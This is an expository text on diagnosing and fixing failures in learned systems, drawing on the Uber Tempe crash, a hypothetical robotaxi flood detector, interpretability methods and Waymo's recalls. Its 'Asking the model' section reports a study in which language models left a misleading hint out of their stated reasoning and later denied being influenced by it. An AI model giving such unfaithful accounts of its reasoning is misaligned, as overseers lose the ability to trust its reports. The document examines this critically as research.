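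### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's records to reconstruct what its software had done.

| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted movement |
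|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between driving along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
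| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving steadily across the road. It also predicted paths from the usual goal of each kind of object, so it expected a bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross if it consistently labelled them as pedestrians, but it never labelled the woman as one. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

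The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking, because the company was worried about false alarms. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

An engineer can use these findings to predict other failures. Software that drops an object's history with every new label will have trouble with anything hard to classify, not only pedestrians. After the crash, Uber made the software keep the history and ran the crash recordings through a later version. The company reported that this version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The later version also included other changes, so the replay does not show which change caused the earlier braking.

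The NTSB also examined how the car was supervised. The person supervising it was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked whether the remaining one was attentive. Investigators would have missed this weak supervision if they had stopped at the first software fault. Correcting any of several faults might have prevented the death, so the test for a root cause can identify more than one.

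The timeline shows when the label changed, but not what in the sensor data made it change, which limits its use in explaining why a learned model failed.

If the vehicle had instead used an end-to-end design, in which a single neural network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking, investigators would have had the same recordings. But they would have found no sequence of labels and no rule about discarding history, and the network's commands would have shown only that it did not brake in time.

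Investigators could still have experimented by replaying the scene without the bicycle or with a crosswalk painted on the road. If the network braked in 19 of 20 runs with a crosswalk and in 2 of 20 without one, they would have identified the missing crosswalk as a triggering condition. But they would not know whether the network had failed to detect the woman, misjudged where she was going, or given too little weight to a likely collision. Engineers could also train such a network to output labels and predicted paths, but its steering might not depend on those outputs, so investigators would have to test whether they explained its behavior.

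### Changing one feature at a time

The taxi company's engineers know that the detector made the mistake, but not what in the scene caused it. They rebuild the underpass in a simulator, check that the taxi makes the same mistake there, and then change one feature at a time. They run each version 20 times from slightly different positions.

| Change to the scene | Runs in which the taxi enters the water |
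|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 |
| Clean lens | 19 of 20 |
| No rain | 20 of 20 |
| Deeper water | 20 of 20 |
| Daylight | 1 of 20 |
| Street lamp switched off | 3 of 20 |
| Lamp on, its reflection removed | 2 of 20 |

Switching off the lamp removes its reflection but also darkens the scene, so the engineers add the last version to separate the two effects. The results suggest that the taxi fails when it is dark and a lamp is reflected in the water. As a further check, the engineers take a night-time flood in which the taxi stopped and add a reflection. The taxi now enters the water in 17 of 20 runs.

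This method can miss a cause when either of two features is enough to cause the failure. If the reflection of the taxi's own headlights had the same effect as the lamp's reflection, removing either one would leave the count at 20 of 20, and the engineers might dismiss both. They can guard against this by removing features in pairs, although ten features make 45 pairs to test.

### Surrogates and heat maps

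Before 2025, engineers often used two kinds of tool to find the important features of an input without guessing. One is the local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the learned model on inputs close to a particular case. Kuwajima and colleagues name LIME as one of the best-known examples. For an image, LIME makes many copies, hides random patches in each, records the model's score for each copy, and fits a formula that adds up a contribution from each visible patch. The fit gives more weight to copies that more closely resemble the original.

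A sum of contributions can misrepresent how the model works. Suppose the detector's score for "wet asphalt" is 0.9 when both the reflection and the dark sky are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. If each patch is visible in half the copies, independently of the other, and all copies count equally, the best-fitting formula is −0.1 plus 0.4 for each visible patch. It predicts a score of 0.3 with the reflection alone, when the true score is 0.1. An engineer would wrongly conclude that the reflection has some effect by itself. The detector may also react to the grey squares that hide the patches, since real camera images of streets don't contain them.

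The other tool is the heat map, which colours each part of an image by its supposed importance to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output score would change if a pixel changed slightly. A heat map is useful for debugging only if it is faithful, meaning it shows what actually determined the output.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether several kinds of heat map depended on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. This changed the maps made with plain gradients and GradCAM, but not those made with Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

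Looking at the maps was a poor way to detect the problem. With two other methods, a bird remained recognisable in the map after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. Some maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using a learned model. An engineer could easily mistake such a map for an explanation because it outlines the right object.

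Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of these results might be artefacts of the tasks. If a picture contains little except a bird, faithful maps from two very different models could both highlight the bird. Their objection weakens the case against particular methods but doesn't show that those methods are faithful. Even a map that changes with the model can highlight the wrong pixels.

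The engineers can check a heat map by editing the parts of the image it highlights. In the taxi example, the map highlights the lamp's reflection and a lane marking. Painting over the reflection changes the detector's label in 18 of 20 frames, while painting over the lane marking changes it in only one. The map is right about the reflection but wrong about the lane marking, which the engineers could not have known from the map alone.

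### Finding similar failures

So far the engineers have studied one flood. To see how far the problem extends, they run the detector on 400 recorded encounters with standing water, most of them shallow puddles. It mistakes the water for asphalt in 80 of the 400.

They can divide these cases into slices by hand. *Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems* (Santhanam, 2020) describes a method that derives slices from a product's requirements and looks for those with poor results. Automatic slice discovery does not need slices defined in advance. An algorithm turns each image into a list of numbers, usually the activity in one layer of a neural network, so that similar images have similar lists. It groups images with similar lists and ranks the groups by failure rate. A person or a language model then describes what the images in a group have in common.

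Describing the group is the least reliable step. Suppose the algorithm finds a group of 84 images that includes 66 of the 80 mistakes. An engineer calls it "underpasses at night" because most of the images show an underpass at night. The engineers then label all 400 encounters. When a lamp was reflected in the water at night, the detector was wrong in 45 of 60 encounters in underpasses and 23 of 30 on open roads. It was wrong in only 12 of the other 310 encounters. The group's common feature was the reflection rather than the underpass. Nobody had noticed the mistakes on open roads because the puddles there were too shallow to stall a car.

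An algorithm that examines many groups will also find some that have high failure rates by chance. Suppose a model fails on 10 percent of all cases, regardless of conditions, and the algorithm examines 1,000 separate groups of 50. About nine of them will have 11 or more failures, more than twice the average rate. Engineers should therefore look for groups with high failure rates in one part of the data and measure those groups' failure rates in another.

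### Tracing the mistake to the training data

Of the 4,000 training images that show wet asphalt at night, 3,600 contain a streak of reflected lamplight. Of the 500 images of standing water, only 40 show it at night, and two of those contain a streak. A detector that labelled every night-time streak "wet asphalt" would be right on 3,600 of the 3,602 night images with a streak. The detector could easily have learned this shortcut, but the counts alone don't prove that it did. Santhanam notes that debugging is difficult because the fault can lie in the model as well as the data. Poor training settings or a bug in the training software could also be responsible.

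Influence functions estimate how the model's error on a failed case x would change if a training example z had been left out. Statisticians developed them for simpler models, and researchers later adapted them to neural networks. The formula is:

change in L(x) ≈ (1/n) × g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

L(x) is the error on x, and n is the number of training examples. The gradients g(x) and g(z) show how the errors on x and z would change if each parameter changed slightly. The matrix H describes how the average training error curves around the final parameters. If the result is negative, the model would have done better on x without z.

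For example, a model might have one parameter, which it gives as its answer in every case, and an error equal to half the squared difference from the correct answer. If the 100 training values average 4, training sets the parameter to 4. If the correct answer for x is 2 and one of the training values is 10, the gradients are 4 − 2 = 2 and 4 − 10 = −6. H is 1, so the formula gives 2 × (−6)/100 = −0.12. Removing the 10 and retraining actually reduces the error on x by 0.119.

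The estimate is less dependable for a large network. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which often isn't true. For a detector with 50 million parameters, H has 2.5 quadrillion entries, so engineers have to approximate it. The formula also estimates the effect of removing only one example at a time. If the detector learned the same shortcut from 3,600 images, leaving out any one of them would make almost no difference, and an unusual image that had little to do with the failure might rank higher.

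Retraining the detector without the suspect images is a more reliable check, but it takes more computation. The engineers train five versions without the 3,600 streaked images and five without 3,600 other images chosen at random. They train several versions of each because the random seed alone can change a model's behaviour. Only one of the versions trained without the streaked images still mistakes the water for asphalt, compared with all five of the others. For a fair comparison, the engineers need the original training settings, including the initial parameters and learning rates, which Kuwajima and colleagues recommend recording.

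### Looking inside the model

Researchers have recently begun to trace how a large model produces a particular output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Because one neuron in such a model often has several unrelated functions, the researchers trained a more readable replacement for part of the network, using a method they describe in *Circuit Tracing*. The replacement has 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of the features that contributed to the answer.

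When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and activating those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the graph alone, because the intervention changed the answer as the explanation predicted.

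The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The method also treats the model's attention, which determines how information moves between words, as fixed, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied a related method to failures on standard tests of language models. They looked for the first token (a word or part of one) at which an answer went wrong, and asked why the model scored it above a better one. The method works backwards through the network and divides the difference between the two tokens' scores among the words of the input. For example, when Qwen3-0.6B used a comma despite an instruction not to, the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against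 the comma, though it did in a larger model.

Tan and colleagues applied this analysis only to failures that met several conditions, including that replacing the one wrong token corrected the answer and that the model had clearly preferred the wrong token. By their figures, about 196 of 926 failures qualified, with the share ranging from 17 percent for long tasks with digital tools to 41 percent for mathematics. In three of the four tests, the influence of the input words was enough to explain most of these failures. Many of the qualifying mathematical failures remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the model's intermediate layers.

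They also used only models with up to 8 billion parameters and analysed the results by hand. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the description of such graphs, which people had previously interpreted ad hoc. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, their system found groups of features responsible for a trick that made the model give harmful advice. Automation could reduce the work of tracing, but this model was also small. None of these studies explains a failure of a leading model of 2026, and their results suggest that investigators should expect a clear internal account for only a minority of failures.

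For the taxi, the engineers find a group of features in the detector that respond to streaks of light. Suppressing them changes the label to "standing water" in 16 of 20 runs, while suppressing a random group of the same size changes it in one. This suggests that the reflection caused the failure, but it is not conclusive, because suppressing features can put a network into a state that no real scene would produce.

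### Asking the model

A language model will also explain itself if asked. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions that each contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B. With ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 20.7 percent of 1,908 trials. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4 percent of trials. Telling them in advance that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

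The experiment doesn't establish Mehta's conclusion that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. The 20.7 percent includes every trial, whether or not the hint changed the answer, and there was little reason to mention a false hint that the model had ignored. The follow-up question came in the same conversation, so a model could have found the hint by going back to the text. When Mehta instructed models to look for hints in questions that had none, they reported a hint in 68.2 percent of trials. That instruction differed from the follow-up question, but the result shows that models can report hints because someone asked about them.

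The cases in which a model chose the hinted answer are more informative. There were 1,281 of them in the main experiment, and in 382 the reasoning did not mention the hint. Mehta's table of outcomes lists 317 of those 382 as denials in the follow-up, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.4 percent. The follow-up asked both whether the model had noticed a hint and whether the hint had influenced it, so perhaps these models said they had noticed the hint but denied that it had influenced them. Choosing the hinted answer doesn't prove influence, because models also chose one of the other two wrong answers 1,075 times. To find out whether a hint mattered, a tester has to remove it and ask the question again.

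A model's account of why it failed can suggest what to test, but it is not evidence of the cause. The account takes almost no effort to obtain and may include a factor that nobody had considered. However, the model generates it as it does any other text, and nothing guarantees that the words match the computation behind the earlier answer. Suppose the taxi has a language model that answers passengers' questions, and it generates the explanation that the taxi was following the tyre tracks of the car in front. The engineers remove the tracks from the simulated scene, and the taxi still enters the water in 20 of 20 runs.

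### Helping people to find the fault

People may overlook a fault even when an explanation shows it. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested whether a structured review helps people notice such faults. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised to debrief soldiers. For each decision, reviewers consider what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what they would change.

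The 65 participants knew strategy games but had no training in AI. They watched an AI agent lose a game and saw part of its reasoning, in which it predicted the results of possible moves. The reasoning they saw contained ten known faults, such as a prediction that a base would get healthier over time, which the rules do not allow. Thirty-three participants used the structured review, and the others searched as they liked.

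By the researchers' scoring, participants with the structured review found 23.3 percent of the faults on average, compared with 8.0 percent for the others. Of the problems the structured-review group reported, 17.9 percent were real faults from the list, compared with 11.6 percent for the others. The paper describes this group as "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The average share of faults they found was about three times as high.

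This is a large improvement for a method that needs no new technology, but the participants still missed more than three-quarters of the faults. The task was also easier than most real investigations because the agent's predictions were on the screen and the researchers had exaggerated some of the faults to make them noticeable. The taxi's detector displays no reasoning in which a reviewer could spot an impossible step. A structured review can still stop its engineers from settling on the first plausible cause if they have to write down what the detector should have done and why it did something else.

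### Testing the explanation on new cases

The engineers now think that on a dark road, the detector mistakes standing water for wet asphalt when a lamp's reflection forms a streak on the water. Some colleagues still prefer the simpler explanation that the detector fails in underpasses at night. To decide between the two, the engineers build 120 new night scenes, 30 of each of four kinds, all with water deep enough to stall a car. Before running the scenes, they write down what each explanation predicts.

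| New scene | Streak explanation predicts | Underpass explanation predicts | Taxi enters the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underpass, streak | Enters | Enters | 27 of 30 |
| Open road, streak | Enters | Stops | 26 of 30 |
| Underpass, no streak | Stops | Enters | 2 of 30 |
| Open road, no streak | Stops | Stops | 1 of 30 |

The streak explanation is right in 110 of the 120 scenes, and the underpass explanation in 62. The 60 scenes in the first and last rows can't be used to choose between them, because each explanation is right in 56. If the engineers had tested only those scenes, they would have found strong support for whichever explanation they already believed. The manager who closed the underpasses also needs to know the result, because deep water under a street lamp on an open road would stall the taxis too.

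The streak explanation was wrong in ten scenes. In seven of them, the taxi stopped even though the water had a streak, and in five of those seven, wind had ruffled the surface and broken up the reflection. The engineers might narrow the explanation to unbroken streaks, but they would need new scenes to test it, because they would have chosen it to fit those five.

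## Repairing a failure and showing that the repair holds

The taxi company's engineers now have good evidence that version 14 drives into water at night when a street lamp's reflection forms a streak on the surface. They could retrain the detector on more images, edit its parameters directly, write a rule that overrides it, or keep the taxis away from places where it fails. These repairs differ in how closely they address the cause, what else they may damage, and how much the engineers need to know.

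### Four possible repairs

The detector's probable shortcut, labelling every night-time streak "wet asphalt", is right on 3,600 of 3,602 training images. If the engineers add 1,000 images of streaked floodwater, the shortcut is right on only 78 percent, so training will tend to remove it. The engineers have to know which images to add, but they don't have to know what happens inside the network. The new images also have to vary, because if they all come from one flooded car park, the detector may learn to recognise the car park instead of floodwater.

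Retraining can also make the detector worse at something else. It may start to mistake wet asphalt for floodwater, and wet asphalt is far more common than floods. If 50,000 trips a week are on wet roads at night and the new version stops needlessly on 1 in 500 of them, retraining causes 100 needless stops a week while preventing 25 flood failures.

Editing the model means changing selected parameters without retraining. A layer of the network takes a list of numbers k and multiplies it by a table of parameters W to produce the output Wk. Suppose that k is the typical activity for streaked floodwater, and that the engineers want the output v, which leads to the label "standing water". They can replace W with

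W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new table maps k to exactly v. For any other input m, the output changes by the same correction multiplied by kᵀm/kᵀk, which measures how much m overlaps with k. An input with no overlap keeps its old output, and one with an overlap of 0.8 receives 80 percent of the correction.

This makes confusions between similar things hard to fix by editing. The detector mistakes streaked water for streaked asphalt, so the two probably produce similar activity inside it, and an edit that corrects how it handles water may spoil how it handles asphalt. To avoid this, the engineers would have to find the part of the activity that differs between the two surfaces. Editing can be the most precise repair, but it requires knowledge of the model's inner workings that investigators seldom have.

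Engineers can address a failure with a hand-written rule, which leaves the model unchanged. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend enclosing learned models in rule-based safeguards, because a model's accuracy becomes harder to improve as it approaches 100 percent. The taxi company could write a rule that sends the taxi by another route if more than 20 millimetres of rain has fallen in the past hour and the map shows a dip in the road. The rule cannot affect how the detector handles pedestrians, and an engineer can work out in advance which trips it will divert.

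The rule works whether or not the streak explanation is right, but it depends on accurate rain data and maps, and it would not protect a taxi from flooding caused by a burst water main on a dry night. A rule that stopped the taxi whenever the detector reported standing water would be useless, because the detector reports the water as asphalt. Rules can also conflict, for example if one requires the taxi to wait and another requires it to move out of an ambulance's way.

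Narrowing the permitted conditions is the least precise repair. If the company suspends service during flood warnings, and these cover 3 percent of trips, it gives up 15,000 trips a week to prevent at most 25 failures. But the company can act within hours, because it needs only a rough idea of where the failures happen and a reliable way to tell when a warning is in force. Waymo did something similar in its 2026 recall over flooded roads. According to a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April while it was still developing a remedy.

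A company can combine these repairs. It might restrict the service on the first day, add a rule within a week, and lift the restriction once it has retrained the detector and tested the result.

### Changing anything changes everything

When the programmer added the missing leap-year rule to the date function, the correction could affect only the end of February in certain years. Engineers can't confine a change to a learned model in this way, because a small alteration to the data can change the whole model when they retrain it. Kuwajima and colleagues call this property "Change Anything Change Everything".

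The reason is that a neural network uses many of the same parameters for every image. If the training algorithm takes a small step of size η to reduce the error on a new image z, the error on another image x changes by about −η g(x)ᵀg(z), where g(x) and g(z) are the gradients used earlier to trace a mistake to the training data. The detector improves on x if the two gradients point in similar directions and gets worse if they point in opposite directions. With millions of parameters, the effects rarely cancel exactly, so the step changes the error on nearly every image a little, including images of cyclists and traffic lights.

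The rest of the product may also need changing. Suppose the old detector often failed to detect an object for one frame, and engineers made the planner ignore gaps that short. If the new detector stops reporting an object only when the object is gone, the planner now reacts late for no reason. Kuwajima and colleagues therefore want systems designed so that engineers can meet an additional requirement without modifying the model.

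### Counting regressions

A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. To count them, engineers run both versions on the same cases. The results for 10,000 recorded trips might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,350 | 250 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 150 |

Both versions are right on 9,600 of 10,000 trips, yet the new one fails on 250 trips that the old one handled. Equal accuracy means only that these 250 regressions are matched by 250 improvements. With 400 errors each, the number of regressions could be anywhere from 0 to 400. Even if the new version made only 300 errors, all 300 could be regressions.

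Where the regressions fall also matters. Suppose 200 of the trips involve a person in a wheelchair, and the old version handled 190 of them. If 40 of the 250 regressions are among these trips and none of the improvements are, the success rate on these trips falls from 95 to 75 percent, while overall accuracy stays the same.

Some regressions come from a change of random seed rather than from the new images, so the engineers should also retrain version 14 on its original images with a new seed. If that produces 200 regressions, the added flood images may be responsible for only about 50 of the 250. Any of the 250 can harm a passenger, but where the engineers would look for a remedy depends on the cause.

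They can save work by looking first at the trips on which the two versions behave differently. The table shows at least 500 of these, and people can judge 500 trips much faster than 10,000. Somebody still has to decide which version was right. According to Kuwajima and colleagues, the lack of a requirements specification undermines counts such as the number of functions that "produce similar results as before." Two versions of a chatbot may word nearly every answer differently, and a tester has to judge which differences make the answers worse.

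A clean regression test is also weaker evidence than it appears. If the engineers find no regressions in 10,000 random trips, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 500,000 trips a week, that rate would cause 150 new failures, six times as many as the repair was meant to prevent.

### How many trials a repair needs

The engineers also have to show that the repair works in floods. If it doesn't fail in 299 trials, they can claim with 95 percent confidence, by the same calculation as for random trips, that the repair fails in fewer than 1 percent of floods like those in the trials.

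Such trials accumulate very slowly in ordinary driving. If 1 trip in 10,000 involves a flood, the company needs about 3 million trips to collect 299 trials.

| Claim about the failure rate in floods | Trials without a failure | Ordinary trips needed | Time at 500,000 trips a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 percent | 29 | 290,000 | 4 days |
| Below 1 percent | 299 | 3 million | 6 weeks |
| Below 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 30 million | 60 weeks |

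A small service with 5,000 trips a week would take more than 11 years to complete the 299 trials. It would also have to let its taxis drive into floods to find out whether the repair worked. Engineers therefore flood a test track or use a simulator, where they can finish in a month at ten trials a day.

A failure rate of 1 percent may not be low enough. The large service meets about 50 floods a week, so at that rate it could lose a taxi every two weeks. To show that it would lose fewer than one a year, the company would need about 7,800 trials without a failure.

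The trials also have to be new. If the engineers take the 299 scenes from the same simulated streets as the 1,000 training images, the detector may pass because it has learned those streets. If they adjust the software after a failure and run the same scenes again, the second result is weaker evidence, because they have fitted the repair to the test.

### Trials based on a wrong explanation

The bound applies only to the kind of case the engineers test, and they choose that kind based on their explanation of the failure. If they had accepted the rival explanation that the detector fails in underpasses at night, they would have added images of streaked water in underpasses and retrained the detector. They would then have run 299 night-time trials in flooded underpasses, and all 299 might well have passed.

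The engineers could then correctly report a failure rate below 1 percent in flooded underpasses at night. But if the retrained detector had learned to use the underpass as a clue, it might still enter streaked water on open roads about as often as version 14, which did so in 26 of 30 scenes. If five taxis a week met such water on open roads, about four would still stall. A thousand more trials in underpasses would not reveal this, but five on open roads almost certainly would, since the chance of passing all five is about 1 in 24,000. It is therefore worth running some of the trials in conditions that the explanation treats as harmless.

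An explanation can also be too broad. If the engineers blame standing water in general, they may draw their 299 trials from all recorded encounters with it, of which 22.5 percent were at night with a streak. If the repaired detector still fails in 2 percent of the encounters with a streak and nowhere else, it has a 26 percent chance of passing all 299 trials. If every trial had a streak, its chance of passing them all would be 0.2 percent.

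Running version 14 on the same scenes catches some of these mistakes. If the engineers had tested the repair in daylight, for instance, this check would have shown that version 14 also stopped at the water in about 19 of 20 scenes, so a pass by the new version would be little evidence of a repair. The check would not have caught the underpass mistake, because version 14 does fail in underpasses with a streak.

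### Waymo and school buses

Public records describe in unusual detail how Waymo has repaired the same visible failures more than once. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

The fault was a regression. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the software already had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. These features had not caused the fault until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed a different part of the software, which predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, the software sometimes treated the car as being in the school bus's way and moved it on to clear the path.

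Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. The company identified the fault in October and, between 5 and 17 November, installed an update so that its vehicles no longer prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the bus. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last dated 14 November. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

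The school district in Austin, Texas, had by then counted 19 violations. The Robot Report noted that five came after Waymo had assured the district that its updates would solve the problem. Waymo installed the update in stages, so some of the cars involved in those five may not have had it yet. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils were travelling to and from school, which would have limited the conditions in which the cars could drive without waiting for a repair. Tanya Topka, who directed NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed the company to ask whether it would comply and whether it had a software fix.

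An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, at least in part. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The November update had changed how the software weighed waiting against clearing the way, but in this case the software had waited and a person had given it the wrong answer. The update could have passed every test with simulated buses even if none of those tests involved a remote worker.

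The safety specialist Koopman judged that the recall had not fully fixed the problem (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into 2,895 vehicles to assess the remedy and find the causes of the later incidents. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

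This shows that the violations continued, but not that the update had no effect. The installation ended only about eight weeks after the first known case and almost a year before the query. Even if the update had cut the weekly number of violations by two-thirds, most would still fall in the later period, after allowing for school holidays. A proper comparison would need the number of stopped school buses that the cars met in each period.

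Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Before the repair, it had received 12 in about seven weeks. At that rate, two school weeks without a citation would be good evidence of an improvement, so several months is encouraging. However, a citation requires somebody to notice and report the violation, and the first known case in 2025 did not lead to one. It is also unclear from the figure which change helped, because Waymo could have altered its software, its instructions to remote workers or both.

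### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times in the spring of 2026. These events occurred in two cities, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo also submitted. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

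On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The measures taken after Phoenix had evidently not covered such cases, and Waymo restricted its freeway service again.

In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. The amended recall report shows that it began installing new software on 16 June, although ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported on 18 June that a fix was still under development. The update helped the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. It began resuming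 freeway service on 25 June.

More incidents followed in the autumn. Waymo counted eight between 1 October and 6 November in which its cars entered closed lanes, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a car tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

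California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The order remains in force until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter adds that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has given no timetable.

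Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Tests with specialists behind the wheel continued. On 19 November the company filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for it and had taken its cars off freeways in the meantime.

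The other recall concerned people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November, before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

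The record does not show how Waymo tested the June repair, but even a careful test could have missed the remaining weakness. If, for example, its cars met 1,000 closed freeway lanes a week in the autumn, eight incidents in 37 days would be a failure rate of about 0.15 percent. Software that failed that rarely would get through 299 random trials without a failure 64 percent of the time. It would have been even more likely to pass if the closures in the trials differed from those in the autumn.

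The 13 spring incidents also happened on only three days. When every car runs the same software, one confusing arrangement of cones can mislead each car that reaches it. An engineer who treated the seven Bay Area incursions as independent failures could therefore overestimate how much can be learned from them about other construction zones.

### Fewer injuries and repeated failures

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these recalls might suggest. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported. The comparison is Waymo's own, but it covers a very large number of miles.

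Both records can be accurate because they measure different things. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane incidents, and said that the school-bus fault it repaired in 2025 had caused none. A count of injury crashes excludes such events, however dangerous they were. The analysis also ended in June, before the autumn incidents, and Waymo's comparisons cover surface streets, while the construction zones were on freeways.

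Rare events would hardly change the average even if they caused injuries. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same miles and Waymo's cars had 180. If all 13 incursions that spring had also ended in an injury crash, the total would have been 193, and the reduction would have been 81 percent instead of 82.

For a road crew working behind cones, what matters is how often driverless cars enter a closed lane compared with human drivers. No such comparison is public for Waymo. Human drivers also make mistakes of this kind. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same school bus in Austin that the Waymo car passed.

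California's order is consistent with both records. It stops the cars from driving where they had repeatedly failed and leaves them on surface streets, where the evidence that they prevent injuries is strongest. The order may still lead to some crashes if passengers switch to human drivers for freeway trips.

The public documents may not show whether a learned component was at fault in any of these failures. Both recall reports leave the "Description of the cause" field blank. The school-bus report names a change in how the software predicts the behaviour of others. That change may well involve a learned model, but Waymo does not specify whether it did or whether the new predictions were wrong. "Failing to recognize the construction zone" could mean that a learned detector missed the cones or that the map lacked the closure. The priority given to other hazards could have come from training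 or from a number an engineer chose. Each possibility would need a different repair and different trials, so outsiders cannot tell from these reports whether Waymo chose the right ones.
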